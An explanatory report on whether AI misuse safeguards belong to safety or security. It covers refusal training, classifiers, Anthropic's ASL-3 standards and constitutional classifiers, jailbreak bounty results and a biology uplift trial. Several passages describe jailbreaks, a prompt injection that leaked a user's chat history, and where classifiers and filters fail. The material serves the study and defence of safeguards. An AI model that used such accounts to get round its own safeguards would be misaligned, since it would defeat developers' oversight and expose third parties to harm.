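# Misuse safeguards between AI safety and AI security

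## What misuse safeguards are and how safety and security are told apart

A misuse safeguard is a measure that stops or hinders a person who wants an AI model's help in causing harm, for instance in making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. The companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, build such safeguards into almost all their major commercial products and mostly call the work "AI safety". Security engineers and many government officials treat the same work as security, because it faces an opponent who adapts. The choice of word has practical effects because safety and security developed as separate professions with their own methods, tests and regulators, and a safeguard assigned to one may never get the other's attention.

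### The layers of a safeguard

Developers usually stack several measures, since each of them misses things that another may catch.

Refusal training changes the model itself. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer collects a large set of requests the model should refuse, many of them from red-teaming (testing a system by attacking it with permission), and trains the model further until it is unlikely to comply with them. One method gives the model good answers to imitate. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare the model's answers and trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Both methods create a tendency to refuse by changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, so there is no list of forbidden subjects in the weights that an engineer could read and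 check.

A classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that checks the user's request, the model's answer or both, and blocks what it classifies as harmful. OpenAI's moderation service and Meta's Llama Guard are early examples. A developer can retrain a classifier without changing the main model, which makes fixes quicker. But classifiers miss some harmful content and block some harmless content, and one strict enough to stop most people planning a poisoning will also block some toxicologists.

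Later in the sequence, the developer keeps records of how people use the model, monitors them for accounts whose requests form a worrying pattern, and bans those accounts. The developer may learn much more about a person from a month of questions about how a germ spreads than from a single one. These safeguards work only when the developer runs the model on computers it controls, so they can't stop someone from misusing a private copy.

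Access limits apply before anyone types a request. A developer can ask for proof of identity or employment, or restrict a model's most dangerous abilities to a vetted group. These limits suit dual-use abilities, which are useful for both legitimate work and harm. A network's defender and an attacker may ask about a software flaw in identical words, in which case the developer can tell them apart only by knowing who is asking.

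### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its misuse safeguards fail. The user is the attacker, and the harm falls on outsiders, such as the people a weapon would injure or the owners of a network the user breaks into. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against its own user. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which an injection made Amazon's Q, an assistant for businesses, produce a malicious link. Clicking it sent the user's whole chat history to the attacker's server.

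People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaks because both work through text and both make a model do something its developer forbade. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025), for example, often uses "prompt injection" for a user's own attempt to get past a model's filters, which is a jailbreak in this report's terms. The difference matters when deciding whether a safeguard belongs to safety or security. Prompt injection resembles ordinary computer crime, in which an outsider interferes with a product and the customer suffers and wants protection. In a jailbreak, the customer wants the protection to fail, and the usual definitions handle that situation badly.

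### Two older ways to draw the line

Engineers were already debating the difference between safety and security in 1992, when Burns, McDermid and Dobson published *On the Meaning of Safety and Security*. According to a short literature review by Karanikas (2018), *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, they classed an event as a security matter if someone intended the harm and as a safety matter if no one did.

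In nuclear power, roughly speaking, safety deals with accidents and security deals with people who want to cause harm. *Approche comparative entre sûreté et sécurité nucléaires*, a 2009 comparison by France's institute for radiation protection and nuclear safety (IRSN), describes similar risks with different kinds of causes and gives both fields the same purpose, protecting people and the environment. A saboteur who makes a reactor release radiation has therefore breached security, even though the victims live outside the plant and a burst pipe could release the same radiation.

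In aviation, safety covers the technical standards for aircraft and the procedures for flying them, while security covers passenger screening, reinforced cockpit doors and air police. The two can conflict, since a locked cockpit door that keeps hijackers out also keeps out a crew member who urgently needs to get in. In biology, biosafety protects laboratory workers and their neighbours from accidental infection, while biosecurity keeps dangerous germs away from people who would steal or release them. A single measure, such as locking the freezer where germs are stored, can serve both purposes.

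Lin and colleagues use an example from communications to show why the cause of a harm matters even when the damage is the same. Alice sends Bob a message *m*, and noise on the line may garble it. She attaches a checksum, CRC(*m*), a short number that anyone can calculate from the message. Bob recalculates it from what he received, and if the two numbers don't match, he knows something went wrong. This works well against noise, but it doesn't stop Eve, who wants to alter the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new checksum for her own version. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold.

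The other long-standing distinction between safety and security is based on the direction of harm rather than intent. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) describes safety as preventing a system from harming its environment, and security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the information system (nobody reads, alters or disables it without permission). *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes a way to separate the two ideas in Chinese technical writing, borrows a shorter version from Bloomfield and Rushby, in which safety concerns harm the system does to its environment and security concerns harm the environment does to the system. The proposal adds that this describes only a difference in direction and is not a complete definition.

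Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, put both ideas into one scheme. The name stands for System, Environment, Malicious and Accidental. Their aim was to expose the assumptions that people in different industries carry into a shared project, and when they mapped the usage of the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications onto the scheme, they found inconsistencies and overlaps. In Karanikas's summary, a security risk is malicious, originates in the environment and may affect the system, while a safety risk is accidental, arises from the system and may affect the environment. Each description bundles a cause with a direction. Unbundling them gives four combinations:

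| | Harm to the outside world | Harm to the system itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Accident** | Safety by both criteria. A self-driving car fails to see a pedestrian. | Safety by cause, security by direction. A faulty part starts a fire that destroys a plant's surveillance cameras. |
| **Malice** | Security by cause, safety by direction. A user gets a chatbot's help with a weapon. | Security by both criteria. A thief copies a model's weights. |

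The two criteria give the same label in the cells on one diagonal and opposite labels in the cells on the other. Misuse, in the bottom left cell, is a case where they conflict. Somebody means harm, which makes it security, but the harm lands on the outside world, which makes it safety. A good part of the disagreement over the label probably arises only because people learned the words from cases where the criteria agree and now apply them to one where they don't.

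No one may be responsible for that cell. The European Union's Seveso III Directive, the main law on major accidents with dangerous chemicals, applies to more than 12,000 industrial sites and obliges their operators to take all necessary measures to prevent such accidents. It does not require them to analyse security or adopt countermeasures against attack. Yet *Integrated Management of Safety and Security Synergies in Seveso plants* (Ylönen, Nissilä and colleagues, 2021) points out that a physical or computer attack on one of these plants can release toxic gas or cause an explosion, which the directive is meant to prevent. A separate European programme on critical infrastructure covers terrorist attacks on energy installations but not on the rest of the chemical industry. The general duty to take "all necessary measures" could be read as covering attacks, but a plant manager could also read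 it as leaving them out.

Karanikas objects that SEMA's line between system and environment overlooks attackers inside the system, and that a disaster such as Fukushima in 2011 can begin in the environment and still count as a safety event. He also doubts that intent is as clear a criterion as it looks. People often do deliberate things that turn out badly, so he would ask only whether they intended the *outcome*. Practice doesn't always follow even that test. Investigators handled the crash of Germanwings flight 9525 as a safety event, although the co-pilot crashed the aircraft on purpose.

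The boundary between safety and security is also hard to apply to AI misuse because both the user and the victim are outside the model. Harm starts in the environment, passes through the system and returns to the environment, and the model itself may be undamaged. Recent writers on AI differ mainly in which part of that path they examine.

### Three answers for AI

Lin and colleagues use the user's intent to tell safety from security. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding *unintended* harmful outcomes, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. On their account, a security problem requires an asset worth protecting, an adversary, and a vulnerability the adversary can exploit. A bypassed safeguard easily fits this description, and their leading example of misuse as a security problem is an attacker who bypasses a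 language model's filters to get malicious code or disinformation.

This agrees with the nuclear and aviation usage, and it helps developers choose the right tools, just as knowing that Eve is present helps Alice see that she should stop relying on checksums. It is harder to apply to the safeguards themselves. The paper lists human-feedback training and content filters as safety mechanisms, and puts adversarial training (training a model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them) under security. But a chatbot's filter handles everyone's messages. When it blocks a sentence, it would be a safety measure if a careless student wrote the sentence and a security measure if a poisoner did, and the developer usually cannot tell which of them it was. Qi and colleagues concede a grey area, since some people provoke a model out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened in 2016 with Microsoft's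 chatbot Tay. Karanikas's refinement, to ask about the intended outcome, is sensible for an investigator who has evidence after the event, but it gives little help to a company deciding in advance which team should build the filter.

Qi and colleagues avoid sorting whole incidents. They compare safety and security along four dimensions:

- **Objective.** Safety aims to keep the system from harming the outside world. Security aims to protect the system, or some particular property of it, from malicious outsiders.
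- **Threat model**, a statement of who attacks, with what means, and what they want. Security work assumes an adversary. Much safety work assumes none and looks for flaws and accidents, although the authors note that adversaries are becoming a larger part of safety work as well.
- **Problem framing.** Safety work tends to estimate how often something goes wrong, and security work tends to assume the worst case, a difference that carries over into how people test safeguards.
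- **Governance and liability.** Different agencies, budgets and bodies of law have grown up around each. A research programme of the US National Science Foundation on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for that work under another programme.

Misuse concerns both safety and security. The harm that a malicious user does with a model's help is a matter for safety, because safety aims to keep AI systems from causing harm. But the safeguard is a part of the system that must keep working while someone tries to break it, and protecting its integrity is a matter for security. According to the paper, refusal training alone works in fairly benign conditions, but a determined adversary will not send a plainly harmful request and then accept the refusal.

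The distinction between safety and security settles one argument about jailbreak research. Critics said at the time that a jailbroken model's advice on building a bomb was naive and impractical, so the jailbreak hardly mattered. From a security point of view, the safeguard (or "guardrail", in the paper's terms) is a critical property of the system, so its failure is a security failure whatever the answer was worth. A jailbreak that yields nonsense and one that yields a working recipe therefore count as the same kind of failure. The paper accepts this deliberately. It predicts that the hazards will grow with the models, and argues that people should learn to defend safeguards before then. That seems right as a research policy, but a company with little engineering time will still want to know which of the two jailbreaks to fix.

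Separating safety from security also allows a fairer judgment of weak safeguards. Refusal training that an attacker can break may still greatly reduce harm to people who aren't attacking the model. Qi and colleagues want results against attackers and results for ordinary users reported separately. They also warn that each profession has its own bias. A team that cares only about strong adversaries may discard a simple measure that prevents most accidents, and a team that cares only about accidents may overlook attackers. As a rough check for the second bias, they searched a 2023 technical report on Meta's Llama models for "safety" and "security". "Safety" appeared 299 times and "security" five times, never about the security of the AI. The word count is weak evidence of what the engineers did, but it does show which vocabulary they were thinking in.

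The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote with the British government's support, focuses on the resulting harm. In the January 2025 edition, which Lin and colleagues quote, safety includes preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", and malicious use is one of the risks covered. Security has the narrower meaning of resilience "to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of the underlying model's source code". *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), which deals with AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf, uses the words in nearly the same way. Safety is its broad term for dealing with unacceptable outcomes, "whether accidental or adversarial", and security means protecting the system and its assets.

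People read "AI safety" differently, so using it as an umbrella term can still leave a gap like the one in European chemicals law. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who call for "AI safety" rules with attackers in mind, and lawmakers who think the term covers only accidents and leave attackers out. Something similar happened with medical devices in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration already had a risk framework for device safety, but it had to issue guidance in 2014 to make manufacturers consider cybersecurity explicitly, and legislation followed in 2022. Translation adds to the confusion, because Chinese and Russian each have a single word, *anquan* and *bezopasnost*, for both safety and security. American officials who discussed sharing nuclear techniques abroad had to specify which they meant, since they often found safety easier to share than security, where details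 could expose weaknesses in their own systems. An international agreement on "AI safety" that included security without saying so could surprise a country that had kept the two apart in every other field.

Lin and colleagues object to the umbrella definition for a different reason. They accept it for public discussion and high-level policy but think it obscures the choice of tools. This is a fair worry about people who look no further than the broad category, but anyone using the definition can still label a risk "adversarial" and bring in the right experts.

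### One request, three cases

Suppose a person who wants to start an epidemic seeks a chatbot's help with a pathogen. In the first case, he asks plainly and the model helps. In the second, he disguises the request and gets help from a model that would have refused the plain version. In the third, he or someone working for him steals the model's weights and runs a private copy without safeguards. All three cases pose the same danger to the outside world.

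| | Lin and colleagues | Qi and colleagues | The 2025 Report's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Plain request** | Security by intent, though nobody attacked the model | Safety | Safety |
| **Disguised request** | Security | Security for the broken safeguard, safety for the harm | Safety; security as well only if a prompt counts as "technical interference" |
| **Stolen model** | Security | Security for the theft, safety for the harm | Security for the theft, safety for the use |

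The plain request is hard to classify under Lin and colleagues' definitions. The user's malice suggests a security problem, but the formal definition of security covers attacks on the system's data, algorithms or operations, and this user only asked a question and got an answer. Their summary of chatbot risks supports both classifications, since it places the avoidance of "inherently harmful instructions" under safety and the prevention of intentional misuse under security. The case is simpler on Qi and colleagues' account. The user broke no safeguard, because none worked in the first place, so this is a safety problem in which the system did harm.

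The Report's wording does not settle whether a disguised request, a form of jailbreak, counts as technical interference. Its examples of such interference are cyberattacks and leaks, which suggests tampering with the system itself, whereas a jailbreak is text entered through the interface the developer provided. Either reading is defensible. Qi and colleagues' scheme gives a clear answer, but it puts a single event under two labels and very possibly under two departments.

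Stealing the model's weights is a breach of security under every definition here, including the narrowest. In this case, the definitions differ only on what to call the epidemic. Whether a safeguard still works after the theft depends largely on where it operates. Classifiers, monitoring and access limits run on the developer's computers, so they don't cover a stolen copy. Refusal training is part of the weights and is copied with them, but whoever holds the weights can alter them.

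### Who pays and who gets hurt

An organisation that pays for ordinary computer security is usually protecting some of its own assets. A bank that defends its payment system protects its own money as well as its customers, and a developer that defends its model weights also protects its own property. Misuse safeguards mostly don't protect the developer's own assets. The developer pays for the training, the classifiers and the staff who review accounts, and loses some legitimate customers who tire of refusals, but the safeguards protect strangers, who may never have used the product and have no contract with the company.

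The benefits of safety and security measures are also hard to see for the business that pays for them because, as Karanikas reports, nobody knows how many bad events they have prevented. The problem is worse for misuse safeguards, because even when they fail, the harm falls on somebody else.

Liability law could in principle make the developer pay for the harm. Qi and colleagues describe US law on this as unclear. A company that installed no safeguards, and whose model then caused tangible harm, could be liable. If the company followed best practice and users broke through anyway, the users' act might cut the causal link between the company and the harm. An injured third party's claim would then be weaker the harder the attacker had worked to get past the safeguards. The company could also argue, at least when the paper appeared in 2024, that the industry had no settled practice for stopping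 such attacks.

The developer still has reasons to prevent misuse, such as its reputation, possible regulation and the convictions of its staff. These are less direct than a bank's reasons for guarding its vault, and they may weaken when a competitor's model refuses less. Chemical plant operators have similarly indirect reasons to protect their neighbours, and the Seveso rules make that protection a legal duty. Sites that hold the most dangerous material must also have safety reports and emergency plans.

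## Weapons safeguards in developers' risk frameworks

Misuse safeguards mostly protect third parties, so developers' written promises about these safeguards matter. Developers make such promises mainly in frontier AI frameworks, which are published documents describing which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Twelve companies published frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, and California and the European Union have since tied legal duties to these documents.

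Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, compared all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They sort a company's countermeasures into containment measures (information security that prevents people from stealing the model and the model from copying itself elsewhere), deployment measures (which prevent misuse) and assurance processes (which supply positive evidence of safety when the other measures fall short). In this scheme, "security" means protecting the model, and preventing misuse is a separate category.

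The companies' documents divide the work in much the same way. The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had security mitigations for the model weights and deployment mitigations for misuse. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 separately listed safeguards against malicious users, safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer didn't intend), and security controls.

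The frameworks are better evidence of how companies classify the work than of what the companies will do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had the highest score in the comparison, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Those scores measure written commitments, not whether companies keep them. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" to their most important decisions, which makes it hard to tell whether a company broke a commitment.

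### Anthropic's two standards

For its first two and a half years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was organised around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of protections that become stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, in May 2025 when it released Claude Opus 4. The policy required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests, and according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company could no longer rule it out. Anthropic also wanted practice with the protections before it was certain they were needed.

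ASL-3 has one standard for deployment and another for security:

| | Deployment standard | Security standard |
|---|---|---|
| **What it should prevent** | Misuse of the model for CBRN weapons | Theft of the model weights |
| **Attackers in scope** | Individuals or groups with basic technical training | Criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, ordinary insiders, untargeted state campaigns |
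| **Main measures** | Classifiers, monitoring, a bug bounty, exemptions for vetted users | Two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, approved software only |
| **Main evidence** | Red-teaming of the guarded model | Audits and simulated break-ins |

Most of the security measures are similar to those a bank would use, and Anthropic says it took many of them from other security-conscious organisations. A less common one limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights take up a lot of space, the limit makes them slower to steal, which gives the company more time to notice a theft.

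The security standard does not cover state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, and the company narrowed it further in the month it took effect. According to the policy's list of changes (Anthropic, 2026), a revision of 14 May 2025 excluded all insiders who were sophisticated or state-compromised, whereas the earlier text had explicitly excluded only those who were both.

A stolen copy of the model runs without classifiers or monitoring, so a security failure also undoes much of the deployment standard. Someone who jailbreaks Claude gets some harmful answers but not the weights, so security still holds, and Anthropic can close the account and fix the vulnerability.

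Anthropic treats misuse separately from security, but a security engineer would recognise nearly everything in its approach to the deployment standard. The main difference is that the work protects people outside the company. To meet the standard, Anthropic must show that its safeguards withstand "persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. It must map the routes an adversary might take, build several layers of defence, have people attack them, and fix jailbreaks promptly. It also works with threat-intelligence firms that watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

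The standard focuses fairly narrowly on universal jailbreaks, each of which unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain. Anthropic chose this focus because its biosecurity advisers said models would help mainly with long processes, over many conversations. The measures don't aim to keep a user from learning a single widely available fact, such as the chemical formula of sarin.

### The 2026 rewrite

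The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, less careful developers may end up in the lead. The rewrite also introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps, with public goals that Anthropic will grade itself on, and Risk Reports on its released models.

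Anthropic revised the policy several times within months. Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it, which is much weaker than a promise to pause. Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance, the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, changed the threshold for *novel* chemical and biological weapons.

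Anthropic kept its misuse safeguards when it rewrote the policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new weapon, the company plans to extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use.

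Misuse and theft are now less sharply separated, though. The policy recommends that a developer make one strong argument that small groups won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". That seems like an improvement, since an attacker will take whichever route is easier and a company could meet two separate standards without comparing them. The measures supporting that argument are still divided into obstacles to jailbreaking and precautions against theft.

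### How constitutional classifiers work

Anthropic's deployment standard relies mainly on what it calls constitutional classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how to build them:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifiers should allow and what they should block. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not. The list of harmless subjects is essential, because it keeps the classifiers from blocking too much.
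2. A language model without refusal training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
3. Software multiplies these examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A language model also invents new attacks, and the developer adds a stock of harmless requests to reduce false alarms.
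4. The developer trains two classifiers on the result. An input classifier reads the user's request, and an output classifier reads the answer while the main model is still writing it.
5. If either classifier's score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange, in the middle of a sentence if necessary.

The output classifier has the harder job, because it has to judge unfinished text. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability *p* that the *complete* answer will turn out harmful, given the tokens so far. During training it pays a penalty for a wrong estimate at every position. In use, however, one high score ends the answer for good, and a lower score three words later can't bring it back. Sharma and colleagues therefore change the estimate gradually during training:

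*p* = (1 − *ω*) × (current score) + *ω* × (highest score so far)

The weight *ω* starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training. At *ω* = 1, training matches how the classifier will work in practice, but the classifier learns only from the highest-scoring token in each answer. This can make training unstable, so *ω* increases gradually.

This method lets the developer respond to a new threat by editing the rules and generating new examples from them. The classifiers on Claude Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, and Anthropic later used classifiers on Claude Fable 5 to guard against hacking.

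### The tests of 2025

For the first large test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, in which firms pay outsiders who report flaws. It invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 183 of them actively took part. They received ten forbidden CBRN questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got all ten answered. A language model compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards and counted it as a success if it contained half as much of the key information.

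Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on this, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of their 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. Nine succeeded on more than six, but none got more than five answers as detailed as the unguarded model's. One report at first looked like a complete success. The classifier had caught the harmful answers, but a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens afterward. Such mistakes are routine in computer security, and a test of the classifier alone would have missed this one.

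The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict for ordinary use. The team then trained smaller classifiers with a longer list of harmless subjects, this time to guard against chemical weapons, and tested them with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

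These results come from different systems. The system that withstood thousands of hours of attacks by people refused nearly half of all requests, while the system that added few refusals had been tested only against automated attacks.

The team also measured what each layer contributed, using a sample of prompts from the bounty. About 16% worked on a model with no safety training, and 14% worked on a model with refusal training. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and both classifiers together reduced it to 0.5%. Refusal training alone did very little here, but the test somewhat understates its effect. The attackers had often toned down their questions to get past the classifiers, and a model is less likely to refuse a question that sounds innocent.

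In February 2025 Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's blog post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people got past at least one question and together spent around 3,700 hours trying. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Four participants then did, one with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak, and the company paid the four a total of $55,000.

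Anthropic points out that the contest was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a would-be poisoner might have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it would normally have fixed them. Both points are fair, but a serious group could spend much longer than a week on an attack and wouldn't report what it found.

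### Whether partial jailbreaks matter

The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak. He thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. Anthropic's threat model implies that such a jailbreak would be of little use to a novice who wants a weapon, because the novice needs help with many steps and can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

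Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple calculation. Their most successful attacker got detailed answers to six of the ten questions, so they assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a process. If the process has ten steps and partial answers are no help, the chance of completing it is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. Even when they assume partial answers help somewhat, they find that the safeguards could reduce a model's contribution by several orders of magnitude if there are many steps.

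The calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard, which probably overstates the safeguards' effect. An attacker who fails at one step can try again, ask another model or look in a textbook. The steps also differ in difficulty. Anthropic says the processes it worries about often have one or more bottleneck steps, and a partial jailbreak that covers the bottleneck could help an attacker more than one that covers everything else. In the bounty, only four reports contained an answer to the most resistant question, while more than 30 answered the easiest. The safeguards' effect therefore depends heavily on whether the most dangerous questions are also among the most resistant, and the published results don't identify the questions.

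### The successor system

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further attacks on the original design and describes a replacement. The original output classifier evaluated only the answer, and some answers look harmless without the question. The new "exchange classifier" evaluates both together.

To save money, the system now works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a very simple classifier, reads internal activations that the main model already computes as it writes, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. OpenAI also filters in two stages, but its first stage checks whether a conversation is about biology at all, whereas Anthropic's checks for signs of an attack.

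Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. The paper defines a serious vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. During December 2025, the system also ran on real traffic without blocking requests, and would have refused 0.05% of them. It needs about 3.5% of the extra computing that the paper's version of the old system needed.

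The saving in compute is the best supported of these gains. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the earlier paper, but the old design refused only 0.073% when they measured it themselves, so the real reduction is modest. Their claim that the new system is the most robust they tested rests on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for an intermediate version. The improvement over the original design, which had 13 in 695,000, is more convincing, although the questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

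A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for another intermediate version, with substantial effort and automated tools. The finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore applies only to the bounty's participants and the hours they spent.

Jailbreaks can also make a model's answers less accurate. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% and 49% under two of the known attacks. A novice who got past the filter this way would get noticeably worse chemistry advice, though the gap between the two results suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy less.

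### The cost to legitimate biologists

Most of the mistakes made by a filter against biological weapons affect people who work with biology. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers, which targeted chemistry, increased wrongful refusals more noticeably for chemistry questions than for traffic in general. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

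This does not show up in an average over all traffic. If one request in 200 concerned laboratory biology and all wrongful refusals fell on those requests, an overall wrongful refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that one biology request in ten was wrongly refused. Both assumptions are invented, and the second is extreme, but they show why a small percentage may not reassure a virologist.

Developers could instead remove dangerous knowledge from the model before anyone uses it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, explains why they don't rely on this in *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report on its practices. The same material on pathogens that might help an attacker also helps a model assist with vaccines, and removing all of it would make the model much less useful to medicine. On this view, a classifier is the milder measure because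 it leaves the knowledge in place and a developer can switch the classifier off for particular people.

Anthropic exempts some users from certain classifiers. Organisations with an established relationship with the company can apply, and Anthropic checks that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed the usage policy. It continues to monitor exempted users and can restore the classifiers if it suspects misuse. Developers have since set up similar vetting for hacking tools.

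This is a reasonable answer for a pharmaceutical company or a large university. It does less for a graduate student, a small laboratory or a researcher in a country where Anthropic has few customers, who may be just as legitimate but have no relationship with the company. Anthropic says it collects complaints about wrongful refusals and uses them to refine the classifiers, which should slowly help these people too.

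### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The case for accepting these drawbacks depends on uplift, how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. Models had done well on written biology tests, but someone who knows what to do can still contaminate every sample. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested for uplift directly in the largest public randomised trial of its kind.

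In the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a stand-in virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Of the participants, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants got no instructions or help beyond safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, and had to work out for themselves which materials they needed.

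Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed all three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). This was the main outcome, and the difference was not statistically significant (*P* = 0.759).

There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, just short of statistical significance. The chatbot group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In a pooled analysis of all the tasks, which they had not planned beforehand, Hong and colleagues estimated that a chatbot makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a moderate benefit.

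Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, those with chatbots came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for another core task.

The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within two months. But there were only nine successes in total, too few to tell whether the models had no effect or doubled a small chance of success. For the main outcome, the success rate with a model could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter of the control group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. The participants were also students on a fixed schedule, whereas someone planning mass murder might have more time, more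 training or a partner. Even a small increase in the number of people who succeed could matter if each success could start an epidemic.

Claude Opus 4 was new when the trial began, but it had successors by the time the results appeared in February 2026. Anthropic seems to have taken precautions in May 2025 before they were needed, at least against beginners working alone, which is roughly what the company said it was doing. The trial can't show how long those precautions remained unnecessary.

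### Alignment work, security work and the teams that do it

These safeguards combine methods from different traditions. Refusal training comes from alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The Frontier Model Forum classes it under "behavioral alignment", with training that keeps a model's goals appropriate when it works on its own. Anthropic counts it among the protections that applied before ASL-3.

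Most of what ASL-3 added comes from security. Anthropic says it modelled its bug bounty on best practice for valuable software. The lists of attackers in and out of scope, the market surveillance and the rapid repairs have similar origins. Layered defence draws on both security and the study of accidents. Security engineers call it defence in depth, but Sharma and colleagues explain theirs with the "Swiss cheese" model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. In this model, each layer has holes, and harm gets through only when the holes line up. The model is more optimistic for misuse than for accidents, because an adversary looks for places where the holes line up.

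Classifiers are hard to assign to either AI safety or AI security. Anthropic describes its classifier method as similar to Constitutional AI, an earlier technique for aligning Claude with written principles, but also trains the classifiers on attacks and has outsiders try to break them. The Frontier Model Forum treats filters as tools against both misuse and misalignment, since a filter can stop a dangerous answer whether a malicious user asked for it or the model produced it unprompted.

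Anthropic's organisation also mixes AI safety and AI security. Its Safeguards Research Team developed the classifiers, but the company published its blog post about them under the heading "Alignment". Since version 3.0 of the policy, the roadmap has listed Safeguards, which covers misuse, as a separate area alongside Security, Alignment and Policy. The company also aims for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bug bounty participants combined.

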